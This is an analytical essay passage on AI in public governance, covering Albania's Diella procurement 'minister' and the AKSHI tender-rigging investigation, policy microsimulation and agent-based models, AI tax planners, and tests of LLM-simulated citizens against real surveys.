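ALICE and Prozorro's indicators help people decide what to inspect. Albania's government made a much larger promise about its system, Diella, which began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services and documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet. MercoPress (2025) quotes his promise that Albania would become a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption", and the statement that ministers no longer had any say over bids.

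A week later, an avatar of Diella addressed parliament on a large screen. Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. According to Fortune (2025), they boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The opposition suspected the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how.

Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article from January 2026, quotes Prime Minister Rama as calling Albania "a country of cousins", where complete fairness is hard to achieve. In a country of fewer than three million people, officials who evaluate bids will often know someone at one of the firms. A program has no such ties, and the government says that auditors will be able to examine its work, but the people who write the program and enter its data may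 still have ties to bidders.

Kaltrina Shala, a technology lawyer, objected soon after the appointment that nobody can question Diella, that it does not explain its decisions and that it bears no political or legal responsibility. Shala would have preferred the government to establish a legal basis for the system's decisions before appointing it (*Diella*, 2025). The question of legal responsibility also arises for systems presented with much less show.

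Albanian law had allowed AI in procurement since March 2024, but in very general terms. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, finds that the amendments allowing it neither manage the risks nor make clear who is accountable. At a public discussion in June 2026, Brojka added that past procurement data are incomplete and only partly digital. A model trained on tenders that officials had steered to the same few firms might keep favouring those firms while appearing impartial.

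### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, under house arrest. AKSHI runs the government's digital infrastructure and buys much of its technology. Prosecutors suspect that the two officials helped a criminal group rig tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

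Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still helps in judging the promise behind Diella, because prosecutors describe how people allegedly rigged technology contracts. The most detailed description is in Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), a report from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network.

According to prosecutors, AKSHI officials demanded security clearances for work that involved no classified information, which excluded most competitors. One example was a tender for the Civil Aviation Authority. The way officials set the maximum price was also open to abuse, because they averaged cost estimates from firms that later bid for the contract and so had reason to quote high figures.

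One competing businessman kept offering lower prices and appealing against the results. In August 2025, men posing as investigators kidnapped him and threatened his family until he agreed to withdraw the appeals. Rama presented the new minister a month later.

An impartial program that evaluated bids could have stopped only part of this. Officials also allegedly used their discretion to decide that the winner met the criteria, and disqualified competitors that had offered lower prices. A program might have applied the criteria equally to every firm. But it would still have rejected firms without the needless clearance, compared the remaining offers with an inflated maximum price and chosen a winner correctly under the rules. A tool could help with the earlier steps, for example by flagging the clearance requirement in a civil aviation contract or by estimating costs without relying on the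 bidders. Albania plans to use AI for specifications and cost estimates. But AKSHI led the working group that wrote the requirements for the new procurement system, although the World Bank's approval of them provides some outside scrutiny.

The accused have not stood trial. In August 2026, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two owners of technology companies, but that none had been indicted and the investigation was continuing. By 3 November, the High Court had replaced the former director's house arrest with milder measures after the defence appealed. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that she must appear before the judicial police twice a month and may not leave the country.

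The investigation has grown. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that police arrested a businessman at the centre of the case in late August, and BalkanWeb's *Rrjeti i Agasit* describes suspected links to the police and the intelligence service.

The case also offers some support for the government, which did not interfere in the investigation, according to a scholar quoted in Alfapress's translation of a *New York Times* report. If that is right, Albania's independent prosecutors have so far done more to expose procurement corruption than its virtual minister.

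### Whether Diella has decided any tender

Diella had almost certainly not evaluated or awarded any tenders by 17 November 2026. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In June, a Public Procurement Agency official listed bid evaluation among the functions the government planned to give to AI, according to *Working Group for Chapter 5* (European Movement in Albania, 2026).

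The government has given confusing dates for bringing AI into procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, reported that the economy minister aimed to do so by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted the minister as saying that use of AI would start during the autumn.

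On 17 November, the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. The public broadcaster's headline credited Diella with the presentation (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Prime Minister Rama's speech was more modest. He said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, and the official summary added that humans would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). This is a considerable, though probably sensible, retreat from the promise to take decisions on bids away from people.

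These dates make some of the praise for Diella hard to understand. According to Koha, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had made decisions on public tenders more efficient and impartial. The finding dates from December 2025, when the system was not yet evaluating bids. Diella also won a government innovation award in Dubai in February 2026, chosen from more than 1,500 entries.

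Albania's plans contain useful ideas. Firms that bid for contracts currently have to collect certificates from many offices. Under the new system, each firm would have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so an evaluator could see the information at once. Like the payment reforms in India, this would work by changing the procedure, which would remove many occasions for a small bribe. It depends more on reliable registers than on AI. Diella would also oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the examination of bids, but the plans are vague about how.

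Rama argued as well that Albanian procurement was already better than its reputation, and gave these figures.

| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures negotiated directly, without a prior notice | 2.4% last year | 31% in 2012 |
| Contracts with a single bid, 2025 | 23% | 32.3% in the EU |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the EU |
| Score from SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the EU | 81 out of 100 | Highest in the region |

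The fall in direct negotiation is impressive, although it is measured in procedures rather than money, so a few large contracts could matter more than hundreds of small ones. All of the progress came before the new system, so it is evidence for Albania's earlier reforms, not for AI.

The other figures are less reassuring given the AKSHI case. A tender can have several bidders and still be unfair if the buyer has excluded everyone else by requiring an unnecessary clearance. The share of small firms does not rule out favouritism either. A company that prosecutors place at the centre of the case had revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024, well under the EU's €50 million limit for a medium-sized firm.

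### Writing a tender for one vendor

In Bellingham, Washington, an employee used ChatGPT to write contract requirements that favoured one vendor. Officials have always been able to tailor specifications, but doing it well takes some skill because every requirement needs a plausible reason. A language model can supply the technical vocabulary and the reasons in seconds.

Favouring a vendor is not enough to show corruption, because employees may sincerely believe that its product is better or want to avoid the trouble of changing suppliers. Even without corruption, other firms lose a fair chance and the city may pay too much.

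Such drafting is a problem for systems like ALICE because regular expressions find only wordings that somebody has anticipated, and a language model can express the same restriction in many other ways. A better test would be to count the firms that could meet the requirements, however they are worded. Auditors could use a language model to compare a specification with the products on the market, then ask the buyer to justify each condition that excludes a serious competitor.

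Using a chatbot can also leave evidence that a private conversation with a supplier would not, because the prompt may include the purpose of requirements that the finished specification only lists. A city that keeps its employees' chat logs and lets auditors read them has a record of intent that procurement investigators seldom get. This works only when employees use an official account, and someone who expects an audit can easily use a personal phone instead.

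## Models that compute a policy's effects before it is adopted

The programs in Brazil and Ukraine examine purchases that officials have already planned. Governments also use models earlier, to estimate the effects of a new tax, benefit or procurement rule before adopting it. Most of these models leave out corruption, and the most widely used kind uses almost no AI.

### A benefit change for three households

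Microsimulation calculates the cost of a benefit household by household. Suppose a country pays parents €200 a month for each child and withdraws 25 cents for every euro the household earns above €1,000. The government wants to raise the payment to €300.

The model first calculates what each household receives now. Household B has two children and earns €2,200, so it starts with €400 and loses €300, a quarter of €1,200, which leaves €100. Under the new rule it starts with €600 and ends with €300, a gain of €200. The model multiplies this gain by the number of households that B represents, then does the same for the rest of the sample. A real sample has thousands of households instead of the three used here.

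| Household | Monthly earnings | Benefit now | Benefit after | Gain | Households represented | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one child | €800 | €200 | €300 | €100 | 100,000 | €10 million |
| B, two children | €2,200 | €100 | €300 | €200 | 50,000 | €10 million |
| C, one child | €2,000 | €0 | €50 | €50 | 200,000 | €10 million |

The reform costs €30 million a month. Only a third of the money goes to the poorest group, which might surprise a minister who saw the reform as help for the poor.

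So far the calculation assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. Before the reform, household C earned too much to get the benefit, so with an income tax of 20 percent it kept 80 cents of the last euro it earned. Now it also loses 25 cents of benefit and keeps only 55. Earning €200 less used to cost the household €160, and now it costs €110. If half of the C households cut their earnings by €200, each receives another €50 in benefit and pays €40 less tax. This adds €9 million to the cost of the reform, bringing it to €39 million, 30 percent more than the first estimate.

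Other behaviour could lower the cost. If only 60 percent of the newly entitled C households claimed the benefit, the original €30 million would fall to €26 million. The benefit rules contain no information about either response, so the analyst has to take both from other research or guess.

Even the direction of people's response to a policy can be hard to predict. In *Exploring the importance of incentive responses for policy projections*, Van de Ven (2017) simulated a rise in income tax rates. The rise improved the government's budget by £33.5 billion in 2016 if nobody responded and £41.7 billion if people could respond fully, presumably because some worked more to make up for lost income.

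### EUROMOD and PolicyEngine

The European Union's microsimulation model, EUROMOD, covers all 27 member states. It combines a household income survey with tax and benefit rules that national experts update each year, according to the European Commission's *EUROMOD* page. The University of Essex developed the model, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has run it since 2021. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Taxation and social policy for households*, researchers and policymakers across the EU use it widely.

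EUROMOD is static, so household C would go on earning €2,000. It also usually assumes that people claim every benefit they are entitled to and pay all their tax, although users can adjust for unclaimed benefits or evasion in some countries. These assumptions would be especially misleading where officials steal. For example, a model of India's rural employment scheme that made similar assumptions would count wages kept by officials as villagers' income. EUROMOD's developers check its results against official statistics, which tests whether it reproduces the present system but not whether it can predict a reform's effects.

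PolicyEngine, an open-source model, uses machine learning to correct data from British household surveys, which include too few people with high incomes and under-record some kinds of income. It trains random forests on tax records to fill in missing incomes, then adjusts how many households each surveyed family represents until the totals match official statistics.

*HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024) describes how HM Treasury tested PolicyEngine against its existing model. For national insurance, a British payroll contribution, almost 60 percent of the two models' results were within 0.5 percent of each other. Income tax results matched less well, possibly because the Treasury had trouble finding equivalent variables in the two models. Such a test can reveal programming errors, but two models that agree may share wrong assumptions. The Treasury was exploring PolicyEngine at the time but did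 not use it. The Nuffield Foundation, one of PolicyEngine's funders, reports on its page *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* that people in government and think tanks across the political spectrum now use PolicyEngine's tools.

### How forecasts compared with outcomes

The most quoted forecast errors are weak evidence about policy models. In March 2024 Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), expected the government to borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the gap to persistent inflation, high interest rates and a later decision to spend more on public services. A model could have calculated the cost of every existing policy perfectly without predicting any of these.

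Britain's reform of disability benefits is a better test. In 2010 the government assumed that a new benefit, the personal independence payment, would cost 20 percent less than the one it replaced. The OBR's *Welfare trends report* (2019) found that by 2017–18 it cost around 15 to 20 percent more than the old benefit would have. Nobody could observe what the old benefit would have cost by then, so the OBR projected it under three assumptions, and the new benefit was more expensive under all of them.

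The worst mistake was in the evidence for the OBR's 2012 forecast, which relied on a trial of the draft rules with 900 current or former claimants. The claimants had volunteered and were unlikely to resemble new applicants. The assessments were hypothetical, and the government later changed the criteria. Based on the trial, the OBR expected 35 percent of new claims to succeed, but the rate settled at around 45 percent. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have led to the same error and made the OBR more confident in its forecast.

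The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used microsimulation to forecast the effects of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded subsidised health insurance. CBO's *Record of Projecting Subsidies for Health Insurance Under the Affordable Care Act* compares two of its forecasts with the actual results.

| | Forecast of March 2010 | Forecast of May 2013 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of subsidies, 2014–15 | 14% too high | 14% too low | – |
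| Cost of subsidies, 2016 | 43% too high | 29% too high | – |
| People under 65 with insurance, 2016 | 92% | 89% | 90% |

The coverage forecasts were very good, but the cost forecasts for the same year were poor. This is possible because the government pays much less in subsidies for a person insured through an employer. CBO attributes most of the cost errors to the economy and to how people and employers responded, and a smaller part to court rulings and later rule changes. Forecasts by other organisations were generally much too high in all three years.

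Forecasts of what tax measures will raise have a similarly mixed record. The OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures* found that yields in five of six categories fell short of the forecast, by 15 to 65 percent. But the OBR had mostly picked these measures because it knew their forecasts were wrong. Of the more than 80 measures it had evaluated by then, about as many raised more than forecast as raised less.

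### Agent-based models

In a microsimulation, one household's choice normally does not affect its neighbours. An agent-based model simulates people or firms that follow behavioural rules and react to each other, which makes it useful for studying habits that spread, such as tax evasion.

Suppose a street has ten shopkeepers, and each starts evading tax once a certain number of the others do. The first evades whatever the others do, the second needs one other evader, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. Each evasion triggers the next until all ten are evading. Now suppose the second shopkeeper needs two other evaders instead of one. Only the first then evades. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same reasoning to explain why one crowd may riot while a similar one does not.

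Researchers calibrate such rules by adjusting them until the model reproduces past data, but different rules can fit the same data. If the records show one evader among ten shopkeepers, the other nine might each need to see five others evade before doing so themselves, or this might be the street where the chain narrowly failed to start. If one more shopkeeper began to evade, the total would stay at two on the first street but soon reach ten on the second.

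A model should therefore also predict data that its builders did not use. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) applies this test to rule changes in a crowdsourced fact-checking system. The researchers use language models to suggest, from the text of each new policy, how contributors might respond. They fit an agent-based model to activity up to a cutoff date, with a penalty for straying far from those suggestions. They then freeze the model's settings and compare its forecasts with what happened next. A finance ministry could require this test for any agent-based model it buys.

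### Simulating officials who divert money

Guerrero and Castañeda's Policy Priority Inference is an agent-based model of corruption in a national budget. A government divides its money among policy issues, such as health and roads, and puts an official in charge of each. The official contributes part of the allocation and diverts the rest. *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* (2019) defines the official's benefit as:

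F = (I + P − C) × (1 − θf)

Here, I is the issue's development indicator, which gives the official political status, P is the allocation, and C is the official's contribution. θ is 1 if the government catches the official and 0 otherwise. The penalty f depends on the country's rule of law. An official with an indicator of 0.4 and an allocation of 0.5 who contributes 0.3 has diverted 0.2. If f is 0.5, the official's benefit is 0.6 if not caught and 0.3 if caught.

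The government cannot see C directly. It learns of a diversion only through a signal such as a leaked document or a media scandal, as *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) explains. The government then cuts the budgets of the officials it has caught and prioritizes the issues furthest from their targets. Officials learn by trial and error, and in *How do governments determine policy priorities?* (2019) each settles on a level of corruption at which the possible penalties are bearable.

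In this model, stronger rule of law should reduce diversion by raising the penalty and moving money away from corrupt officials. But the subtitle of *Does Better Governance Guarantee Less Corruption?* (2019) refers to a "loss in effectiveness of the rule of law". One possible reason, based on the formula, is that progress on one issue spills over to others. If better roads improve a health indicator, the health official gains status without contributing more and has less reason to spend the money properly.

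This is a plausible account of how an anti-corruption reform might achieve less than expected, but the model infers the diversion of money rather than measuring it. The model assumes that larger thefts send stronger signals and are therefore easier to detect, which may not hold when an official has skilled help hiding the money. It also converts national indicators of the rule of law and control of corruption into probabilities. Such indicators often depend on perceptions, which UNODC considers unsuitable for tracking corruption. The results are therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for estimating how much money a particular ministry has lost.

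### Removing rigged rules from Chinese auctions

*Rigging the Scores* (Chen, 2025) starts from much more detailed evidence, the bids in public procurement auctions in one Chinese province. Evaluators score each bid on price and quality, and an auction normally needs at least three bidders. A corrupt official can write quality rules that only one firm meets, and that firm can find two others to submit losing bids. In a 2013 auction for organic fertiliser, the winner scored 68.4 out of 70 for quality and the losers scored 21.2 and 17.2. A court later sentenced the official in charge to seven years in prison, and the winner admitted promising a 5 percent kickback.

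Chen's statistical test checks for similar gaps. In an honest auction, a firm has no reason to offer far more than it needs to win, so the winning score should be close to the best score its strongest rival could afford. In about 65 percent of auctions, the losers were too weak to fit this pattern.

To check the test, Chen asked five procurement experts to read 500 calls for tender without knowing who had bid. They found signs of tailored rules in 91 percent of the auctions that the test had flagged and 38 percent of those it had passed, so the test clearly helps identify such rules. The 91 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts found these signs in 75 percent of the whole sample, by the counts in Chen's 2024 draft. An unnecessary rule may also result from carelessness rather than a bribe.

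Chen then simulated a reform in which anonymous experts review each call for tender before the auction and the buyer removes unnecessary rules. The model estimates firms' costs from auctions that looked competitive, uses characteristics such as size and state ownership to predict costs in the rigged auctions, and recalculates the bids. Prices fall by 12.2 percent, quality rises by 4.3 percent and the total score rises by 6.8 percent. With two more bidders in each auction, the score rises by 9.6 percent, which Chen reports as a 10 percent gain in social welfare.

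Chen's assumption that each rigged auction is missing two bidders is a weak point. After investigations of corrupt officials, the average number of bidders rose by 0.169 and the probability of rigging fell by 5.8 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.9 missing bidders per rigged auction, and Chen cautiously adds only two. But if the investigations attracted firms for reasons other than the fall in rigging, even two may be too many.

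The simulation also assumes that the experts find every tailored rule, that nobody bribes them and that the buyer obeys. It measures welfare by the auction's own score, so the result depends on how well the remaining criteria reflect what the public needs. Like the simulated audits in Brazil, it leaves out how officials might adapt. They might replace precise unnecessary rules with vague ones, which the experts had already noticed in nine of the flagged auctions. The 10 percent gain also seems to apply only to auctions with a predetermined winner, so the average gain over all auctions would be smaller.

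A simpler reform would raise the weight of price by 10 points, leaving officials less room to favour a firm on quality. In the same model, this changes the average score by −0.7 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reform makes rigged auctions cheaper but also lowers quality in honest ones.

### Letting an AI choose the policy

Chen chose two reforms and simulated each. Other researchers let a program search for the best policy. The best-known early example is the AI Economist of 2022, from the software company Salesforce. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. Simulated workers on an island learn how to earn a living, while a planner learns which tax rates produce the best result for the whole economy. The workers and the planner keep adapting to each other.

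The island is itself a set of assumptions about what work exists, what people want and whether they can hide their income. The review *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) is therefore wrong to describe this approach as working without prior knowledge or modelling assumptions.

Newer systems replace the simple workers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker has an invented biography and decides how much to work, while a planner searches for the best US federal tax rate for each bracket. Whenever the rates change, workers become more or less sensitive to tax, so the planner has to recalculate them. *TaxAgent* (2025) adjusts taxes as its simulated households respond. Both systems depend on language models behaving like real taxpayers.

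Work on monetary policy is at an earlier stage. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (October 2026) proposes training a language model inside macroeconomic models. It reports ten checks of the simulators, but its tables for the main policy-learning runs still contain placeholders.

A program that uses a model to search for the best policy will favor policies whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner tries 100 tax schedules that would all work equally well, and the model's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of €2 billion. The schedule that looks best will appear to be about €5 billion better than average, purely by luck.

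Systematic errors are worse. Suppose a planner uses the static model of the three households to find the cheapest way to guarantee €300 per child to families earning under €1,000. The planner will withdraw the benefit at 100 cents per euro instead of 25, because in that model nobody works less. In reality, a parent of one child would have €1,300 before tax whether they earned €1,000 or €1,300, so many would choose to work less. An analyst comparing three sensible reforms might never come across this flaw, but a program trying thousands very likely would. A government can reduce the risk by testing the winning policy in a second model with different assumptions, and then in one region.

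Somebody also has to decide what the planner should maximise. With €30 million a month, a planner set to help the poorest would give €300 to each A household. One set to treat all families equally would give each about €86, and one set to keep people in work might choose a different policy. Each policy is optimal for its own goal, and computation cannot settle which goal is right. According to *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, the developers at Salesforce hope the AI Economist can provide an "objective tool" for studying policies, but only the search for the best policy could be objective, not the choice of goal. In *LLM Economist*, the workers' own goals even include a language model's judgement of whether they are satisfied.

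### Whether the models improve decisions

There is very little direct evidence that these models have improved government decisions. Medaglia lists simulating policy impacts among the benefits of AI and mentions a British project that used generative AI to help people visualise evidence and refine policy options in workshops, but gives no comparison with decisions made without the tool. The Treasury's test of PolicyEngine compared one model's output with another's.

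The best evidence is indirect and is about the forecasters. After the disability reform, the OBR stopped certifying the savings from proposals with so little detail, and it now tries not to rely on a single source. Ministers should therefore see better estimates, but they may not act on them. In 2016 the government announced a change to the same benefit that would have saved £1.3 billion a year by 2020–21, and withdrew it five days later.

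The UK government's *Spring Statement 2025 health and disability benefit reforms* estimated that a package of benefit changes would save £4.8 billion by 2029–30, not counting any effect on employment. The government later dropped the tighter disability criteria, at a cost of £3.9 billion according to City AM's *Autumn Budget*. The estimates may have influenced that decision, but their influence is hard to separate from that of politics.

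Such reversals also create a version of the selective labels problem, because nobody can check a forecast for a policy that never took effect. If governments tend to abandon reforms with bad forecasts, the forecasts that can be checked will be mostly favorable ones, including some that were too optimistic.

A field experiment could provide better evidence. England has 313 local schemes for reducing council tax, and PolicyEngine plans to analyse how they affect household budgets. Researchers could give the analysis to a randomly chosen half of the councils before they next revise their schemes. If every council stated its goals beforehand, the researchers could see whether the councils that received the analysis came closer to their goals than the others did.

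## Simulated citizens tested against real ones

Like the artificial workers in *LLM Economist*, simulated citizens are useful only if language models respond roughly as real people would. Researchers can check this fairly easily by asking real people the same questions. If the answers roughly match, a ministry could use simulated citizens to test opinion on a reform faster and more cheaply than with a survey.

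### From a profile to a poll

To simulate a citizen, a researcher writes a short profile, such as one of a 63-year-old woman in Busan who finished high school, runs a shop and lives with her husband. They then instruct a language model to answer as this woman, describe a policy and give the model a fixed set of answers to choose from. The researcher repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other profiles, usually chosen to reflect the population's mix of ages, regions and education, and counts the answers as a pollster would.

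Some profiles contain only demographic facts. Others include a real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcript, and researchers call the result a digital twin.

In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) used an OECD survey of adult skills to build 3,200 simulated Canadians and had them rate 20 policies in Canada's new AI strategy. 99.5 percent of the ratings of support fell in the upper half of the scale, which is hard to believe of any real public. Ratings of personal benefit were lower. Among agents modelled on people who had never used a digital device, 12 percent of these ratings fell in the upper half, compared with 63 percent among those with higher technology use. That gap is plausible, though an official could have guessed it. Das and colleagues do not treat the ratings as estimates of Canadian opinion, and a government shouldn't either without comparing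 them with real people's answers.

### What a good match requires

The easiest test for a simulation is matching the average answer, and it can pass while getting almost everything else wrong. The table shows an invented city that is considering a congestion charge. Half of its residents own cars.

| | Real residents in favour | Simulated residents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 40% | 20% |
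| People without cars | 80% | 100% |
| All residents | 60% | 60% |

The simulation gets the average exactly right, but it doubles the difference between the groups, from 40 percentage points to 80. It also leaves out the fifth of people without cars who oppose the charge, so a mayor who relied on it would not know to ask why they object. Researchers therefore also compare the spread of opinion within each group and the differences between groups.

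Policymakers often care more about how opinion would change than about what people think now. For example, they may want to know how many more car owners would accept a charge if the city halved it. To test a simulation on this, researchers can describe the full charge to one random group of people and the halved charge to another, do the same with simulated people, and compare the effect of the lower charge on real and simulated opinion. The most demanding test is to predict something that happened after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the answer may already be in that data.

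### Early results

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as "silicon sampling". They gave GPT-3, an early language model, the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. According to the summary in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), GPT-3's simulated answers reproduced the distribution of opinions and the correlations between them reasonably well.

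A year later, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers could match broad averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. This is a problem for governments because two analysts could word the same question slightly differently and report different public opinions. Xia, Horian and colleagues summarise the study in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), where they also try to improve on profiles that contain only demographic facts. Their simulated Dutch tenants answered more accurately when the profiles also described the costs and benefits that different types of tenant see in a renovation.

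Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. Das and colleagues report that the agents reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a large American survey, 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair standard because people contradict themselves, but it means the agents matched fewer than 85 percent of the answers. If participants repeated 80 percent of their own answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68 percent. An interview also takes much longer than a survey question, so the method saves money only if a government can reuse the agents many times.

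### How newer models do

Some of the best results come from marketing. PyMC Labs worked with Colgate-Palmolive to develop a method that converts a model's written reaction to a product into a rating. In 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method reproduced the ranking of products by purchase intent with about 90 percent of the reliability of a repeated human survey, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

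Opinion on public questions has proved harder to simulate. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins in 2026 and found that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The errors resemble those in the congestion-charge example. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026) found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

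Models seem to predict a country's average opinions better than the opinions of individual citizens. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) simulated respondents to the European Social Survey. When the profiles did not name the country, the simulated national averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones. Naming it raised the typical correlation to 0.52. But the simulation recovered almost nothing about individuals' answers, and a regional average of real survey data predicted the national figures better than the model did. A government with an old survey from the region might therefore get better estimates from that survey than from a simulation.

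A simulated population can also match the real percentages for each question but combine opinions in the wrong way within individuals. For example, many voters who want lower taxes may also want more generous pensions, while the simulation assigns these views to different people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared such combinations of answers on two surveys. In the main tests, every language model did worse than a crude method that picks each of a person's answers independently. The crude method had the advantage of using the real percentages for each question. Once the researchers corrected the language models with the same percentages, the models beat the crude method, but not a statistical method that also used the real correlations between answers.

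### Responses to a change

Simulations have had mixed results in predicting how people respond to a treatment. The most encouraging finding for anyone who wants to test a policy message comes from research cited in the European study, in which GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person did less well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they predicted 71.7 percent of answers correctly but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

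Asking people to predict how others will react may be a serious alternative to simulating them. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), survey respondents predicted the results of five experiments that were described to them. In all five, the real effect on humans fell within the margin of error of the respondents' average prediction. They were worse at predicting how digital twins had responded, presumably because the twins did not respond as people do.

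Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, compared language models' answers with earlier experiments in which people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China faced needless delays or paperwork while software analysed their facial expressions. GPT-4o and GPT-5 correctly identified anger, frustration and confusion as the three main emotions in Germany. In mainland China the main emotions were fear, surprise and anger, but none of the four models tested had fear in its top three. Adding cultural background to the prompts mostly did not help, and it made Gemini 3 Pro's answers for mainland China worse. The pilot covered one scenario, and facial expressions are a doubtful measure of what people feel, so the evidence for a difference between countries is only suggestive.

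### Predicting what nobody knew yet

Elections are a clean test of prediction because no model can train on a result that does not exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated voters with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. On a measure that gives large misses extra weight, the simulations missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. The difference is modest, and Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people.

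Tests on elections may also overstate the method's accuracy, because so much has already been published about how Americans vote. Another Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump. The same system was wrong by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, the kind a ministry nearly always asks when considering a new policy.

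Tests on past events are less reliable. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried to predict whether 99 bills on AI would pass. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on bills that passed and on bills that failed. A model given only the text scored 0.80, while a simple rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. A simulation with several agents scored 0.96, but it used models trained after 64 percent of the bills, so many of the outcomes may have been in their training data.

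Many simulations are not tested against real citizens. Le and colleagues cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies of generative agents, which are language models that act as people in a simulation. Fifteen of the studies relied only on subjective judgments of whether the results were plausible. This is a very weak test, because a language model can produce plausible text about people even with little information about them.

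### The Korean surveys

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested the opinions of simulated citizens and how those opinions change in discussion. They used 640 invented South Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had each choose between two positions on eight policy questions. The questions came from national surveys on the environment (about 3,000 respondents) and the low birth rate (about 2,800). The table shows five of the questions, with answers from the main model, GPT-6-sol.

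| Share choosing the first position | Real Koreans | Simulated citizens | Model without a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary action | 54% | 43% | 18% |
| Flexible work before higher leave benefits | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Tax breaks before cash for families | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Easier housing loans before reserved housing | 53% | 98% | 49% |
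| Average gap from real Koreans, all eight questions | – | 31 points | 41 points |

Guessing an even split on every question would have been off by only 9 points, because real Koreans were fairly divided on most of these choices. The simulation produced near-consensus where real opinion was divided, and its majority was sometimes on the wrong side.

The simulation did no better than chance at predicting differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. Simulated people within a group were also much too alike. When the researchers used the original questionnaire for three environmental questions, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with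 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

The four demographic facts reduced the average gap from 41 points to 30, but adding a full life story did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points, and GPT-6-sol was off by 33 when the researchers gave it American profiles and questions from Pew surveys. The researchers ran all six models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and some of the models were small, so larger models with reasoning switched on might do better. But GPT-6-sol was no more accurate than the much older GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that general progress in language models does not by itself solve the problem.

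### A simulated debate and a real one

Jang and colleagues then had the simulated citizens debate for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side. The agents answered each other's points and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35 and 50 percent of them changed position.

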